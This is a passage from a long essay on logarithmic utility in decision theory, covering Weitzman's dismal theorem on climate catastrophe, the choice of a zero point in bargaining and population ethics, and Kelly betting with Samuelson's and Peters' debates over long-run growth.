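which is infinite. But the expected logarithm is −ln 2 × Σ n × 2^(−n) = −2 ln 2, so the agent finds the game as good as a quarter of today's consumption for certain. Bernoulli's logarithm tames this game for the same reason that it tames the original, since doubling or halving an amount changes its logarithm by a fixed step. For an agent with γ = 2, the utilities themselves double in size at each toss, and expected utility is minus infinity.

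### Does an infinite price matter for policy?

Several economists replied that a government can learn very little from the price of an infinitely small purchase. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, argued in 2009 that an infinite price only means that people should set aside more than an infinitely small amount. Once they do, future consumption can't fall below the amount set aside, so the price becomes finite.

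Millner turns this into a short proof. If the agent can move an amount a from the present to the future without loss, the best choice satisfies

U′(1 − a) = β × E[U′(c + a)]

At a = 0 the right-hand side is infinite, so the agent should transfer something. As a approaches 1, the left-hand side becomes infinite, so the agent shouldn't transfer everything. Exactly one amount in between is best. In the coin-tossing game with β = 1, the logarithmic agent should transfer about 36% of its present consumption. The agent with γ = 2 should transfer about 37%, even though it values the game without a transfer at minus infinity. Karp also found that, in a simple two-outcome lottery, the best transfer is about as sensitive to the discount rate as to the probability of catastrophe. This weakens Weitzman's suggestion that catastrophic tails matter more than the discount rate.

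Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, makes the related complaint that the theorem contains no policies. Only the differences between options matter for a choice. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they are irrelevant to asteroid policy, however terrible they are.

McKitrick, in *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, attributes the infinite price to the use of ln c, which approximates the percentage change in consumption poorly when changes are large. McKitrick uses exact percentages instead, sets γ = 2, and assumes that all changes in a range with losses of up to 95% are equally likely. The resulting willingness to pay is 13.3% of current income. But Weitzman defines y as ln c, so there is no approximation to correct. McKitrick's answer is finite because he chose a different distribution, in which consumption stays well above zero even in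 the worst case. If the range extended to losses of 100%, the price would be infinite, even for a logarithmic agent.

Millner is unconvinced by the argument about transfers because it assumes that people today can send consumption to the future with certainty. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so catastrophe is conceivable under a wide range of climate policies. A realistic policy changes the odds of catastrophe but doesn't guarantee a minimum level of consumption.

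To see when this matters, Millner lets the probability density of a temperature rise T fall like T^(−g) for large T, and lets consumption fall like T^(−d). A larger g means a thinner tail, and abatement spending may increase it. A larger d means that damage worsens faster as the planet warms. Expected utility is then finite only if

g > 1 + d(γ − 1)

Millner writes η for relative risk aversion and γ for the damage exponent, so the condition in the original is g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

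One influential model of climate sensitivity gives g = 2, and Nordhaus's DICE model of the climate and the economy uses d = 2. With these values, expected utility is finite only if relative risk aversion is below 1.5. Weitzman later estimated damages that imply d ≈ 6.7, which lowers the limit to 1.15 (by coincidence, the same as Levy's). If the condition fails at every level of abatement, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity. Some method of comparing infinite values might still rank the policies, and *Evaluating the Infinite* argues that treating all prospects with infinite means as equivalent could be a serious mistake. Millner considers a method that cuts off the tail and then moves the cut-off further and further out. If this method picks out any best policy, that policy is to spend everything on abatement.

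At a relative risk aversion of 1, the last term vanishes and the condition becomes g > 1. Every power-law tail satisfies this, since otherwise the probabilities couldn't add up to 1. The damage exponent d no longer matters, because the logarithm turns T^(−d) into −d ln T, and the average of ln T is finite for every such tail. So Millner's reply restores the dismal theorem for agents who are a little more risk averse than the logarithmic agent, but not for the logarithmic agent itself, as long as consumption stays above zero.

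### How fat are the tails?

Critics also doubt that the world has tails as fat as Weitzman's. In Nordhaus's simplified version of the theorem, the density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, where k now measures how quickly very low levels become rare. Expected utility is finite if k > γ − 2, and the price of the first sure unit is finite if k > γ − 1. For a logarithmic agent (γ = 1), both are therefore finite whenever k is above zero. The price is infinite in Weitzman's model because the fat tail is in the *logarithm* of consumption, which makes extremely low levels much more likely. There is no obvious economic reason to put the fat tail in one variable rather than the other.

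Weitzman's prior is open to question too. Millner sees no good argument that consumption growth has a scale parameter of the kind the prior describes. Maximum entropy, another standard method for expressing ignorance, gives a prior that falls exponentially with s, and Millner says this would make the tail thin. The tail would be thinner than a power law, but in Weitzman's example with normally distributed y, the price would still be infinite, because the price for a known s grows like exp(½γ²s²), faster than an exponential prior falls. A finite price there would require much more confidence that s is small.

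Physics gives better reasons to expect a limit on warming. Climate sensitivity describes warming after the climate has fully adjusted, and a more sensitive climate takes longer to adjust. Millner shows that, in a simple model with this property, warming at any date has an upper limit even if climate sensitivity has none. Nordhaus uses a 400,000-year record of temperature and carbon dioxide from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica to argue that doubling carbon dioxide should cause no more than about 12°C of warming. He also criticises Weitzman for averaging the 95th percentiles of 22 studies, which exaggerates the tail unless all the studies used the same data.

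Nordhaus tested the tails more directly by examining falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than 50% were not especially rare, occurring in 1.1% of country-years, but the frequency of disasters declined quickly with size. The estimated power-law exponent for the whole sample of disasters was about 4.2. Nordhaus calculated that even a fatter tail, with an exponent of 3, would produce an infinite price only if relative risk aversion were at least 4. The evidence is much thinner for the largest falls. The exponent for falls of more than 70% was about 2.4, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. National disasters are also an imperfect guide to a global one, which would leave no unaffected countries to trade or send aid.

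*Testing the dismal theorem* (2022) examines estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If the theorem holds, the average of these estimates should have no finite limit, and this should be detectable from the shape of their distribution even in a finite sample. Of three widely used climate-economy models, two do not support the theorem, and the third supports it at low discount rates under most estimation methods. Previously published estimates give it qualified support. These tests can detect a fat tail only if the models produce one, so the results depend on how the models represent damage at temperatures no one has observed. The social cost of carbon is also the price of one more tonne, and for a logarithmic agent such a marginal price can be infinite even when the total loss is modest.

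Even if temperature is limited, the expected loss could still be infinite, because consumption might reach exactly zero at a finite temperature. Standard damage functions rule this out by assumption, but Millner objects that they leave some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. The economist Simon Dietz found that another well-known model, PAGE, could drive consumption to zero with a climate sensitivity of only 3°C. As Millner points out, any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite again, even for the logarithmic agent.

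Two damage functions might agree at every temperature up to 20°C but differ beyond it, with one leaving a billionth of today's consumption and the other leaving nothing. If the chance of such warming is 1%, and consumption is otherwise unchanged, the logarithmic agent treats the first as equivalent to a certain 19% loss of consumption and the second as infinitely bad. No observation could tell us which function is right. Nordhaus finds this feature of the usual utility functions unrealistic. They imply that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

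### Putting a floor under consumption

Weitzman himself removes the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die. Utility is positive above D, and zero at D and for the dead. To choose D, Weitzman uses the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from the extra pay or consumption people demand to accept small risks of death. This value, λ, is measured as a multiple of consumption per person. Someone who would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for 1% more consumption has λ = 100, which is roughly the value that surveys of the evidence suggest.

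At the margin, the extra utility from more consumption must equal the expected loss from the added risk, so λ = U(1)/U′(1). Solving for the floor gives

D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

With γ = 2 and λ = 100, D is about 0.01. An analyst would then have to consider losses of up to 99% of consumption, far beyond what climate models of the time examined. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) still presents the theorem with this bound. Weitzman thought the right λ for the end of civilisation, or of life on earth, might be much higher than for an individual.

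As γ approaches 1, the formula tends to D = e^(−λ). For a logarithmic agent with λ = 100, the floor is about 4 × 10^−44 of today's consumption, which is far too low to be a plausible starvation level. If the floor were a more plausible 1%, λ would be ln 100, or about 4.6, and the agent would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for less than half a percent more consumption. Most people demand much more. Weitzman takes the high values people put on their lives as evidence that γ is above 1. A defender of the logarithm could answer that utility need not fall smoothly to its value at death, since death may be a separate state that is much worse than being very poor.

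With a floor in place, the price of a sure unit is finite, but Weitzman warns that it can depend heavily on where the floor is. Enough data will eventually bring the price close to its true value for any fixed λ, but raising λ can push the price as high as we like if the amount of data is fixed. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of catastrophe, the logarithmic agent's price for a sure unit is about 8 × 10^36 when λ is 100 and about 3 × 10^16 when λ is 50. The agent's valuation of the whole gamble hardly changes, since the gamble is as bad as a sure loss of 13.9% of consumption when λ is 100 and 13.8% when λ is 50.

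## What should count as zero?

Weitzman's floor stops utility from falling below its value at D, the level of consumption at which people die. An economist could instead use D as the zero point, counting only the consumption above it. Starvation would then be a zero outcome, and a logarithmic agent would give up almost anything to avoid even the slightest chance of it. People die at D in both models, but the utility of that outcome is finite in Weitzman's and minus infinity in the other.

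As with goodness scores, a logarithmic agent's choice can depend on where zero is set. Suppose the agent can have 2 units for certain or an even chance of 1 or 5. The gamble's geometric mean is √5 ≈ 2.24, so the agent gambles. If we subtract 0.9 from every outcome, the sure option becomes 1.1 and the gamble becomes an even chance of 0.1 or 4.1. The gamble's geometric mean is now 0.64, so the agent takes the sure option.

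| Position of zero on the original scale | Sure amount as good as the gamble, on the original scale | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 2.98 | gamble |
| −10 | 2.85 | gamble |
| 0 | 2.24 | gamble |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | either |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | sure 2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | sure 2 |

The choice of zero also determines how cautious the agent is. If zero is far below the outcomes, the agent values the gamble at nearly 3, its expected value, but if zero is set at the worst outcome, the agent values the gamble no more than that outcome.

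The unit doesn't matter, since multiplying every outcome by ten leaves the ratios unchanged. But the rule does need a scale with a fixed zero, like weight. The utilities that decision theorists derive from an agent's choices don't have one, so it has to come from somewhere else.

### Bankruptcy

The obvious zero for wealth is having no money, which makes the aversion to losing the last cent infinite. But people who go bankrupt usually still have something, such as future wages or relatives who will take them in. Suppose someone with $50,000 in savings and future earnings worth $450,000 can stake all the savings on a fair coin flip. If x counts only savings, no prize is large enough to justify the bet, but if x also counts future earnings, a gain of about $55,600 is enough.

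The second answer seems much closer to how a sensible person would think about the bet. It also makes zero a state with no savings, no earnings and no help, which hardly anyone would survive. Infinite aversion to that is easier to understand, but it amounts to infinite aversion to death, and people accept small risks of death all the time. Debt is still a problem even when earnings are counted, because someone who owes more than they will ever have is below zero, where the logarithm is undefined.

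### The no-agreement point

Bargaining theory has a more principled zero, which is the utility each person gets if they fail to cooperate. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who could both gain by cooperating but must agree on how, and it sets three conditions for a fair bargain. No other available bargain can be better for both. Removing options they would not have chosen must not change the result. And if their positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. The only bargain that always meets these conditions is the one with the largest product of gains.

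In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. The best trade gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, for a product of 60. If Jack also handed over his hat, the gains would be 14 and 3, which have the same sum but a product of only 42.

Multiplying Jack's utilities by ten would multiply every product by ten and leave the bargain unchanged, so nobody has to compare Bill's units with Jack's. Moving the zero, however, changes the bargain. Suppose one person has 100 units of money, another has 20, and they can share a further 100 if they agree how to divide it. Suppose also that each person's utility rises linearly with money. If zero is the no-agreement point, each gets 50. If zero is having no money, the richer person gets 10 and the poorer one 90, leaving both with 110.

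*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant 2022) explains Nash's product as a choice behind a veil of ignorance, where you choose for a group without knowing which member you will be. A utilitarian, in Garrabrant's sense, maximises the average utility over the people you might be, while an egalitarian maximises the utility of whoever does worst. Both need a common unit for different people's utilities, and preferences alone do not determine one.

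Garrabrant assumes that we know the chance of being each person and a zero for each, which he describes as a "default world" that everyone can improve on at once. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Choose the option with the highest expected logarithm of utility, averaging over who you might be. This is Nash's solution, extended to many people with different weights.
2. Rescale each person's utility so that this option gives everyone exactly 1. Rescaling only adds constants to the logarithms, so the choice doesn't change.
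3. Suppose some other option had an average above 1. Near 1, ln x rises at the same rate as x, so shifting a little probability to that option would raise the average logarithm too. But the first step already made that as high as possible.
4. So 1 is the highest possible average, and nobody can get more than 1 unless someone else gets less. The utilitarian and the egalitarian therefore recommend the same option.

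Nash's rule gives infinite weight to avoiding a bargain that leaves any party with no gain. That is plausible, because someone who gains nothing has no reason to agree. This aversion is also much milder than infinite aversion to zero in gambles, because the logarithm applies to each party's *expected* gain. If two people both want a house that they can't share, tossing a coin for it gives each an expected gain of half the house's value, and Nash explicitly allows such bargains. An agent who averaged the logarithms of what people finally receive would value the coin toss at minus infinity, because one person is certain to get nothing. So the plausibility of Nash's rule gives little support to an individual's infinite aversion to a small chance of zero.

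The no-agreement point isn't always clear. The forum post *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that if one of three parties walks away, the other two might still cooperate, so each party's fallback depends on what the others would do. The post avoids this problem by assuming that everyone acts alone unless all agree. Bargainers also have an incentive to exaggerate their fallbacks. When two people divide 100 units, one can raise their share from 50 to 70 by claiming a fallback of 40, if the other believes it.

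### An empty world

For a planner who cares about the total value of all lives, the natural zero is a world with no lives in it. The infinite aversion then attaches to extinction, provided nothing of value exists anywhere else. (A later section deals with gambles on extinction.)

The infinite aversion to zero also applies to some crowded worlds. If bad lives have negative value, a world in which five billion good lives exactly offset five billion bad ones has a total of zero. The planner treats any chance of that world as infinitely bad, but if the world had one extra, barely good life, the planner would treat it as only finitely bad. I can't see why so much should depend on the exact balance.

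The rule can't rank outcomes below zero, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. Multiplying them instead gives absurd results. An even chance of −4 or −9 would have a "geometric mean" of √36 = 6, which beats a sure gain of 5, and doubling both losses would raise it to 12. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* notes the same problem in bargaining, where two losses multiply to a positive number, so the method has to discard any option that leaves someone below zero. That works for bargainers because each of them can refuse a bad deal, but a planner would have to discard almost every action, since almost all of them leave some chance of a future with more suffering than happiness.

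In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) recommends geometric averaging for "natural features" of the world or the self. Wealth, if debt is ruled out, and the number of people alive are plausible candidates because neither can be negative. But the number of people alive is a poor measure of how good a future is, because a planner who used it would prefer two billion people in torment to one billion happy people.

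We also cannot extend the logarithm below zero and keep the infinite aversion to zero. An empty world already has a value of minus infinity, so a world full of torment cannot rank lower. A planner could count every negative total as zero, but would then be indifferent between an empty world and the worst world imaginable. Anyone who thinks that some futures are worse than no future must therefore set zero somewhere other than the empty world.

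### The worst possible outcome

Setting zero at the worst possible outcome gets rid of negative values. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) do this in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, which extends Nash's product to a whole society. They replace the no-agreement point with an "origin", one of the worst states for everyone. A planner would then be infinitely averse to the worst thing that could happen, which seems like the most suitable target.

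But there may be no worst outcome. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that badness has a limit, because extra years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. However terrible a world is, we can usually describe a worse one by making it larger.

If there is a worst outcome, it is presumably far worse than an empty world, so setting zero there removes most of the planner's caution about ordinary risks. Suppose the worst outcome is 100 times as bad as the present world is good, and the planner faces an even chance of losing half the present value. With zero at the empty world, the other outcome would have to double the present value for the planner to accept the gamble. With zero at the worst outcome, a gain of 50.25% would be enough, barely more than the 50% an expected-value maximiser would require.

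The logarithmic rule concentrates its caution near the worst outcome, where it may be excessive. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects to Nakamura and Kaneko's function because a tiny, perhaps barely perceptible change for someone with very low welfare might outweigh enormous changes for others. For instance, raising one person's welfare from 0.001 to 0.002 would more than make up for lowering someone else's from 1,000,000 to 510,000, even though the first person would still be almost as badly off as anyone could be.

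### Distant people and ancient Egypt

A planner who counts all lives must also decide whether to include people whom the decision can't affect. Suppose 20 people are alive, and the planner can accept an even chance of losing 10 of them or gaining 15 more. The geometric mean of the two possible populations is √(10 × 35) ≈ 18.7, which is below 20, so the planner refuses. Then the planner learns of 1,000 people in a galaxy too far away for either group to affect the other. The geometric mean is now √(1,010 × 1,035) ≈ 1,022.4, which is above 1,020, so the planner accepts.

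Eleven distant people would have been enough to change the decision. With 1,000, the planner is no longer infinitely averse to the death of everyone nearby, and would accept an even chance of losing all 20 of them or gaining 21 more.

Derek Parfit made a similar objection famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), although Wilkinson traces it to a 1981 article by Jefferson McMahan. The objection was to the view that a population is better when its average welfare is higher. On that view, whether having a child makes the world better depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, so Egyptology could be relevant to deciding whether to have one. Wilkinson turns this into an objection to decision rules that violate *Background Independence*, the principle that adding the same value to every outcome of two options never changes how they compare. The logarithmic rule violates it because the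 same loss is a smaller proportion of a larger total.

Wilkinson suggests that every concave utility function has this defect, but there is an exception. With u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a is positive, adding b to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by e^(−ab), and the ranking stays the same. So an agent can be risk averse without caring about a known background. The logarithm's dependence on background comes from its concern with proportions, which is also what defenders like about it. (The exponential function has an upper limit, so it has the problems of timidity instead.)

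Harwood doesn't find the dependence obviously absurd. A 10% chance of killing 10 people seems more serious if they are the last 10 people on earth. I think that is right, but it may be because their deaths would also end a species and its culture. That reason would not make an unrelated population in another galaxy relevant.

Harwood grants that a geometric maximiser could conceivably spend large amounts studying distant galaxies before making a decision that affects only people on earth. But the amounts need not be large. If our planner thought the 1,000 distant people were as likely to exist as not, they would refuse the gamble, and would give up only about a twentieth of a life to find out first whether those people exist.

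#### Leaving the background out

The planner could count only what the decision affects. Beckstead and Thomas mention two versions of this idea, counting only value in one's causal future and counting only the difference one makes, and refer to objections to both. The logarithm adds further problems. If the distant people no longer count, the planner's baseline is zero again and the infinite aversion returns. If x is the difference an action makes, doing nothing is a zero outcome, so the planner is infinitely averse to having no effect. The rule also can't rank harmful actions, because their values are negative.

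Garrabrant discusses a related problem in *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the world has a huge number of branches. If an agent cares about the logarithm of total value across all branches, events in one branch change the total by only a tiny proportion, and the agent behaves almost like an expected-value maximiser. Garrabrant replies that an agent could average geometrically across branches instead of adding up their value first, so that the value in other branches would no longer make a change in one branch proportionally tiny.

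That doesn't help with distant galaxies in the same branch, unless the planner averages geometrically across galaxies too. But then a single galaxy with nobody in it would bring the whole average down to zero, just as an empty branch would.

#### Paying the cost and staying fanatical

No reasonable rule can ignore every kind of background. Russell showed this with two tickets for a St Petersburg game that pays 2, 4, 8 and so on. One ticket is valid if a coin lands heads, the other if it lands tails, so they are equally good. Now suppose that, as part of the background, the same game pays out its prizes whenever the coin lands heads. With the heads ticket, the total is 0 half the time, and otherwise the prizes are doubled, giving 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The tails ticket is now clearly better, because it gives the same chances of 4, 8 and so on, but a total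 of 2 instead of 0 the other half of the time.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson responds with a weaker principle, which requires choices to ignore backgrounds only when they are statistically independent of the options. Even this is very demanding. *Stochastic dominance* is the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Wilkinson shows that the two principles together imply fanaticism and almost every verdict of expected value theory. So anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and is risk averse about value has to let some unrelated events affect their choices.

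A logarithmic agent with a positive baseline has that drawback and is still fanatical, because the logarithm has no upper limit. A person might accept the drawback to avoid fanaticism, but this rule does not avoid it.

Distant people can supply the baseline. Suppose our planner can keep the 20 people for certain or take a one in 1,000 chance of a much larger population, with nobody left nearby otherwise. If the rest of the universe is empty, no population is large enough to justify the gamble. If 1,000 people live in a distant galaxy, about 400 billion is enough, and however small the chance of success, some finite population would still persuade the planner. Learning that those distant people exist could therefore change the planner from timid to fanatical.

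## Do arguments from long-run growth justify the rule at the extremes?

Many gamblers and investors follow the logarithmic rule because it makes wealth grow fastest in the long run when they bet repeatedly and reinvest what they win. They do so without any view about how good money is or what counts as zero goodness. For them, zero means going broke and being unable to bet again.

### Kelly betting

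Suppose you can guess a coin toss correctly 75% of the time, and someone will take your bets at even odds for as long as you like. If you stake everything on every toss, your wealth grows by an average of 50% a round, the highest average available. After five rounds you will have 7.6 times your starting wealth on average, but that average combines a 24% chance of having 32 times as much with a 76% chance of having nothing. After 50 rounds, the chance that you have anything left is about 1 in 1.8 million.

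If you stake a fraction f of your wealth instead, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. The logarithmic rule picks the f that maximises

0.75 ln(1 + f) + 0.25 ln(1 − f)

which is one half.

| Stake each round | Average growth per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 14.0% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 7.6% |
| 90% | 45% | −9.0% |
| 100% | 50% | total loss |

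The last column gives the rate that a bettor's actual growth approaches with probability 1 as the rounds go on. Staking more than about 84% makes this rate negative, so a bettor can go broke by staking too much on a very good bet.

The engineer John Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived the formula by imagining a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a noisy private wire while bets are still open. After n bets with W wins and L losses, the gambler's wealth has changed by a factor of (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L. The average logarithm of growth per bet is therefore

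(W/n) ln(1 + f) + (L/n) ln(1 − f)

By the law of large numbers, W/n approaches the probability of winning as n grows, which gives the expression above. The logarithm appears because it turns the product of returns from many bets into a sum. Kelly stressed that its use has nothing to do with how the gambler values money.

The logarithm appears only if the gambler reinvests his winnings. Kelly considers a gambler who can bet one dollar a week but cannot reinvest what he wins. His wealth is a sum of weekly results instead of a product, so he should maximise the expected value of each bet.

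Kelly compared bettors who always stake the same fraction. The statistician Leo Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended Kelly's result to strategies that change over time or respond to past outcomes. Let S\* be the wealth of a bettor who maximises the expected logarithm, and S the wealth of someone using another strategy. Breiman proved that S/S\* almost surely converges to a finite limit, whose expected value is at most 1. If the other strategy is essentially different and never risks losing everything, S\*/S almost surely grows without bound.

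Here, a strategy is "essentially different" if the amounts by which its expected logarithmic growth falls short of the maximum in each round add up to infinity. Someone who always stakes 40% on our coin instead of 50% falls behind the Kelly bettor by about 0.6% a round, and after 1,000 rounds will typically have less than 1/400 of the Kelly bettor's wealth. Staking 40% for the first hundred rounds and 50% from then on is not essentially different, because the total shortfall is finite.

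### One person's path and the average over many

The theorem explains why an average can be a poor guide to one person's outcome. Ole Peters often illustrates this with a coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Fight Finance's *Coin flip games* gives the arithmetic mean of these multipliers as 1.05 and the geometric mean as about 0.949. So someone who has to stake everything each round gains 5% a round on average, but loses about 5% a round on a typical path.

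After 100 tosses, average wealth is 131 times the starting amount, but median wealth is about 0.5% of it, and only 14% of players are ahead. After 1,000 tosses, roughly 1 in 7,000 are ahead, and their enormous fortunes keep the average growing. By Kelly's formula, a player who could choose the stake should bet a quarter of their wealth on each toss, and their wealth would then grow by 0.6% a round.

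*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011) calls the first kind of average an ensemble average, because it covers many imagined copies of the player, and the second a time average, because it follows one player through many rounds. A system is *ergodic* if the two averages are equal. Wealth that grows by reinvestment isn't ergodic, and Peters argues that people should care about the time average because they can't share money with their copies in parallel universes. Other researchers have developed this approach under the name *ergodicity economics*.

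On this view, the logarithm describes how wealth grows when gains and losses multiply, and is not a utility function. A different kind of growth would call for a different function. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment testing this prediction. Participants chose roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and roughly as if they had linear utility when they were added to it. This suggests that people adjust their caution to the way their wealth changes. Whether they should is a separate question, which the economist Paul Samuelson spent decades arguing about.

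### Samuelson's objection

Ross (1999) recounts that the growth theorem led some writers to suggest that any other strategy would be irrational. Samuelson (1971), in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, accepted the theorem but denied that this followed. A strategy that is virtually certain to end with more wealth, and therefore more utility, can still have lower *expected* utility, because the rare cases in which it falls behind may outweigh the rest.

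With the 75% coin, an agent with square-root utility maximises expected utility by staking 80% of their wealth each round, however many rounds there will be. After 50 rounds, a Kelly bettor who bet on the same tosses has a 91% chance of being ahead of them. But the square-root agent values their own strategy as highly as a sure gain of 25% a round, and the Kelly strategy only as highly as a sure gain of 20%. Over 50 rounds, that difference compounds to a factor of almost eight, and it keeps growing with more rounds. For an agent with utility −1/x, the Kelly stake is too large, and they would stake only 27%. Samuelson showed that for every utility function in the CRRA family except the logarithm, Kelly betting is never optimal and never becomes a good approximation, however long the sequence.

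Someone with a deadline may also want a different strategy. Suppose you need to double your money within three tosses of the 75% coin. You could stake half first, then stake just enough to reach the target after a win and everything after a loss. This succeeds whenever at least two of the three guesses are right, which happens 84% of the time. Kelly betting succeeds only 56% of the time, even if you stop as soon as you've doubled your money. Breiman worked out the best strategies for such problems and found that the logarithmic strategy comes close to them when there are many rounds.

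Even hundreds of favorable bets may be too few to protect a Kelly bettor from a large loss. William Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, describes a simulation of 700 bets with an average profit of 14% of the stake. Out of 1,000 simulated Kelly bettors, 870 ended ahead and 166 finished with more than 100 times their starting wealth, but the unluckiest turned $1,000 into $18. Bettors who staked half as much ended ahead 95% of the time, but only one of them made more than 100 times their money. Ziemba recommends Kelly betting for many purposes, but he agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct.

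In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), Samuelson granted that the Kelly bettor would beat him with a probability approaching one, but he didn't regard that as a reason to give up his own tastes for risk.

Peters replies to critics of the infinite-time assumption that an ensemble average is worse because it assumes infinitely many parallel universes. We have only one universe, he argues, whereas real time is finite but can be long. This is a fair reply to anyone who defends expected value by imagining endless copies of a gamble. It doesn't answer expected utility theory, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about single gambles and doesn't require copies.

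Defenders of Kelly betting can still say that they want a high growth rate whatever their utility function is. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Sarah Constantin says the choice is whether you want vanishingly improbable scenarios to dominate your decisions. If you don't, she argues, you should prefer the Kelly strategy, because it does better in almost all other scenarios. The forum post *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* objects that the growth rate is one of many things a bettor could maximise, and that choosing it amounts to declaring that your utility is logarithmic.

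The post seems right about what the mathematics can establish. Constantin's appeal to the likely outcome is still attractive for someone who will make thousands of similar bets, but it fits poorly with how the logarithmic rule treats a single gamble. The case for Kelly betting relies on disregarding outcomes whose probability shrinks towards zero, whereas a logarithmic agent who pays a mugger for a one in a million chance does so because of just such an outcome.

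### A single long shot

Suppose two bettors make identical bets forever, except that in one round, one of them pays 1% of their wealth for a one in a million chance of a vast but finite prize. Their strategies differ only in that round, so the total shortfall is finite and the strategies are not essentially different. Their long-run growth rates are the same whether or not the prize arrives, because the effect of one finite gain or loss on the average shrinks to zero as the rounds accumulate. Breiman's theorem therefore gives no reason to accept or refuse the offer.

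The growth argument applies only if the offer is repeated. Earlier we saw that a logarithmic agent pays 1% of their wealth for a one in a million chance only if the prize would multiply that wealth by about 10^4365. With one such offer a day, the agent would wait about 2,700 years on average for the first win. By then, losses would have reduced their wealth to about 10^−4365 of its original level, and the prize would roughly restore it.

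Breiman assumes that money is infinitely divisible, but real money has a smallest unit. Someone who starts with $50,000 and loses 1% a day will have less than a dollar after about 1,080 losses, and 1% of that is less than a cent. The chance of winning before then is about 1 in 930. So even an agent who meets a mugger every day for three years will probably never reach the long run that was supposed to justify paying.

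Peters points out that the gambles don't have to come one right after another. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so we can group the equivalent gambles in a person's life and ignore the others in between. That makes the growth argument reasonable for investments and insurance, where people face similar choices many times. For one in a million chances, a person would still have to face something like a million such gambles for the argument to apply.

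He also describes a way to calculate the time average from a single round, by dividing the round into many short intervals and applying each possible return for a share of them equal to its probability. For the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, this gives the right growth factor, √0.9 ≈ 0.949. But a player who tosses it once ends up with 1.5 or 0.6 times their wealth, never 0.949 times. The calculation gives the growth rate over many rounds, but it doesn't give someone who has only one round a reason to care about that rate.

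#### Choosing the stake

Kelly named two essential requirements for his theory, reinvestment and control over the size of the bet. The second makes a surprising difference to long shots. If a bet wins with probability p and pays b times the stake, the best fraction to stake is

f = p − (1 − p)/b

A Kelly bettor always stakes a smaller fraction of their wealth than their probability of winning, however large the payout. With $50,000 and a one in a million chance of winning, they would stake less than five cents, even if the payout were 3^^^^3 to one.

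Constantin discusses a less extreme case from a 2020 Twitter thread by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If someone with $100,000 has a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times their stake, the Kelly formula recommends staking about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would stake about $50,000, because his utility was closer to linear in money.

A mugger who understands the formula will set a fixed price instead of letting the agent choose the stake. Suppose the agent would freely stake five cents but must pay either five dollars or nothing. If the prize is big enough, the agent should pay under the logarithmic rule, though five dollars is a hundred times their preferred stake. Kelly's theory doesn't support this payment, because it assumes that the agent can adjust the stake.

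#### Games that come once

Henry Latané (1959), an early advocate of maximising the geometric mean, said that his argument did not apply to unique choices. If a man has one chance to risk his fortune and his life for a great reward, it doesn't help him to know that repeatedly taking such risks would almost certainly ruin him.

The theorem also doesn't apply to Menger's game because the game's expected logarithm is infinite. Breiman's games have finitely many possible outcomes, so their expected logarithms can't be plus infinity. Edward Thorp (2006), who used Kelly's formula at blackjack and popularized it among gamblers, acknowledges that the logarithm has its own version of the St Petersburg paradox. Peters excludes one-time offers like Menger's because time averages are meaningless without a sequence of equivalent rounds.

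Varma tries to raise the same problem for the original St Petersburg game by removing time from it. The player draws one random number between 0 and 1, instead of tossing a coin repeatedly, and writes it in binary. If the first 1 after the point is in the nth place, the prize is 2^(n−1). For example, 0.1 is 0.00011… in binary, so it wins 8 units. Each prize has the same chance as before, so the expected prize is still infinite. A single radioactive atom could supply the number, since its decay time is random and a simple formula converts that time into a number between 0 and 1.

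Varma's other version counts the tosses backwards. In its simplest form, the player tosses a coin a million times, and the prize depends on how many tosses from the end the last head appeared. The expected prize is about half a million units, but a large prize can vanish on the final toss. Varma concludes that such a game produces wild oscillation rather than growth over time.

This objection is only partly right. Peters assumes that each lottery is instantaneous, and the time in his average is the time between one lottery and the next. If a player can buy a ticket for Varma's draw every week, the growth rate is exactly the same as for the coin tosses. The single draw does show, though, that the puzzle about what to pay arises even when the lottery is never repeated. Peters has no time average to offer for that case, so the player has to decide in some other way how much a small chance of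 a large prize is worth.

### A loss that ends the betting

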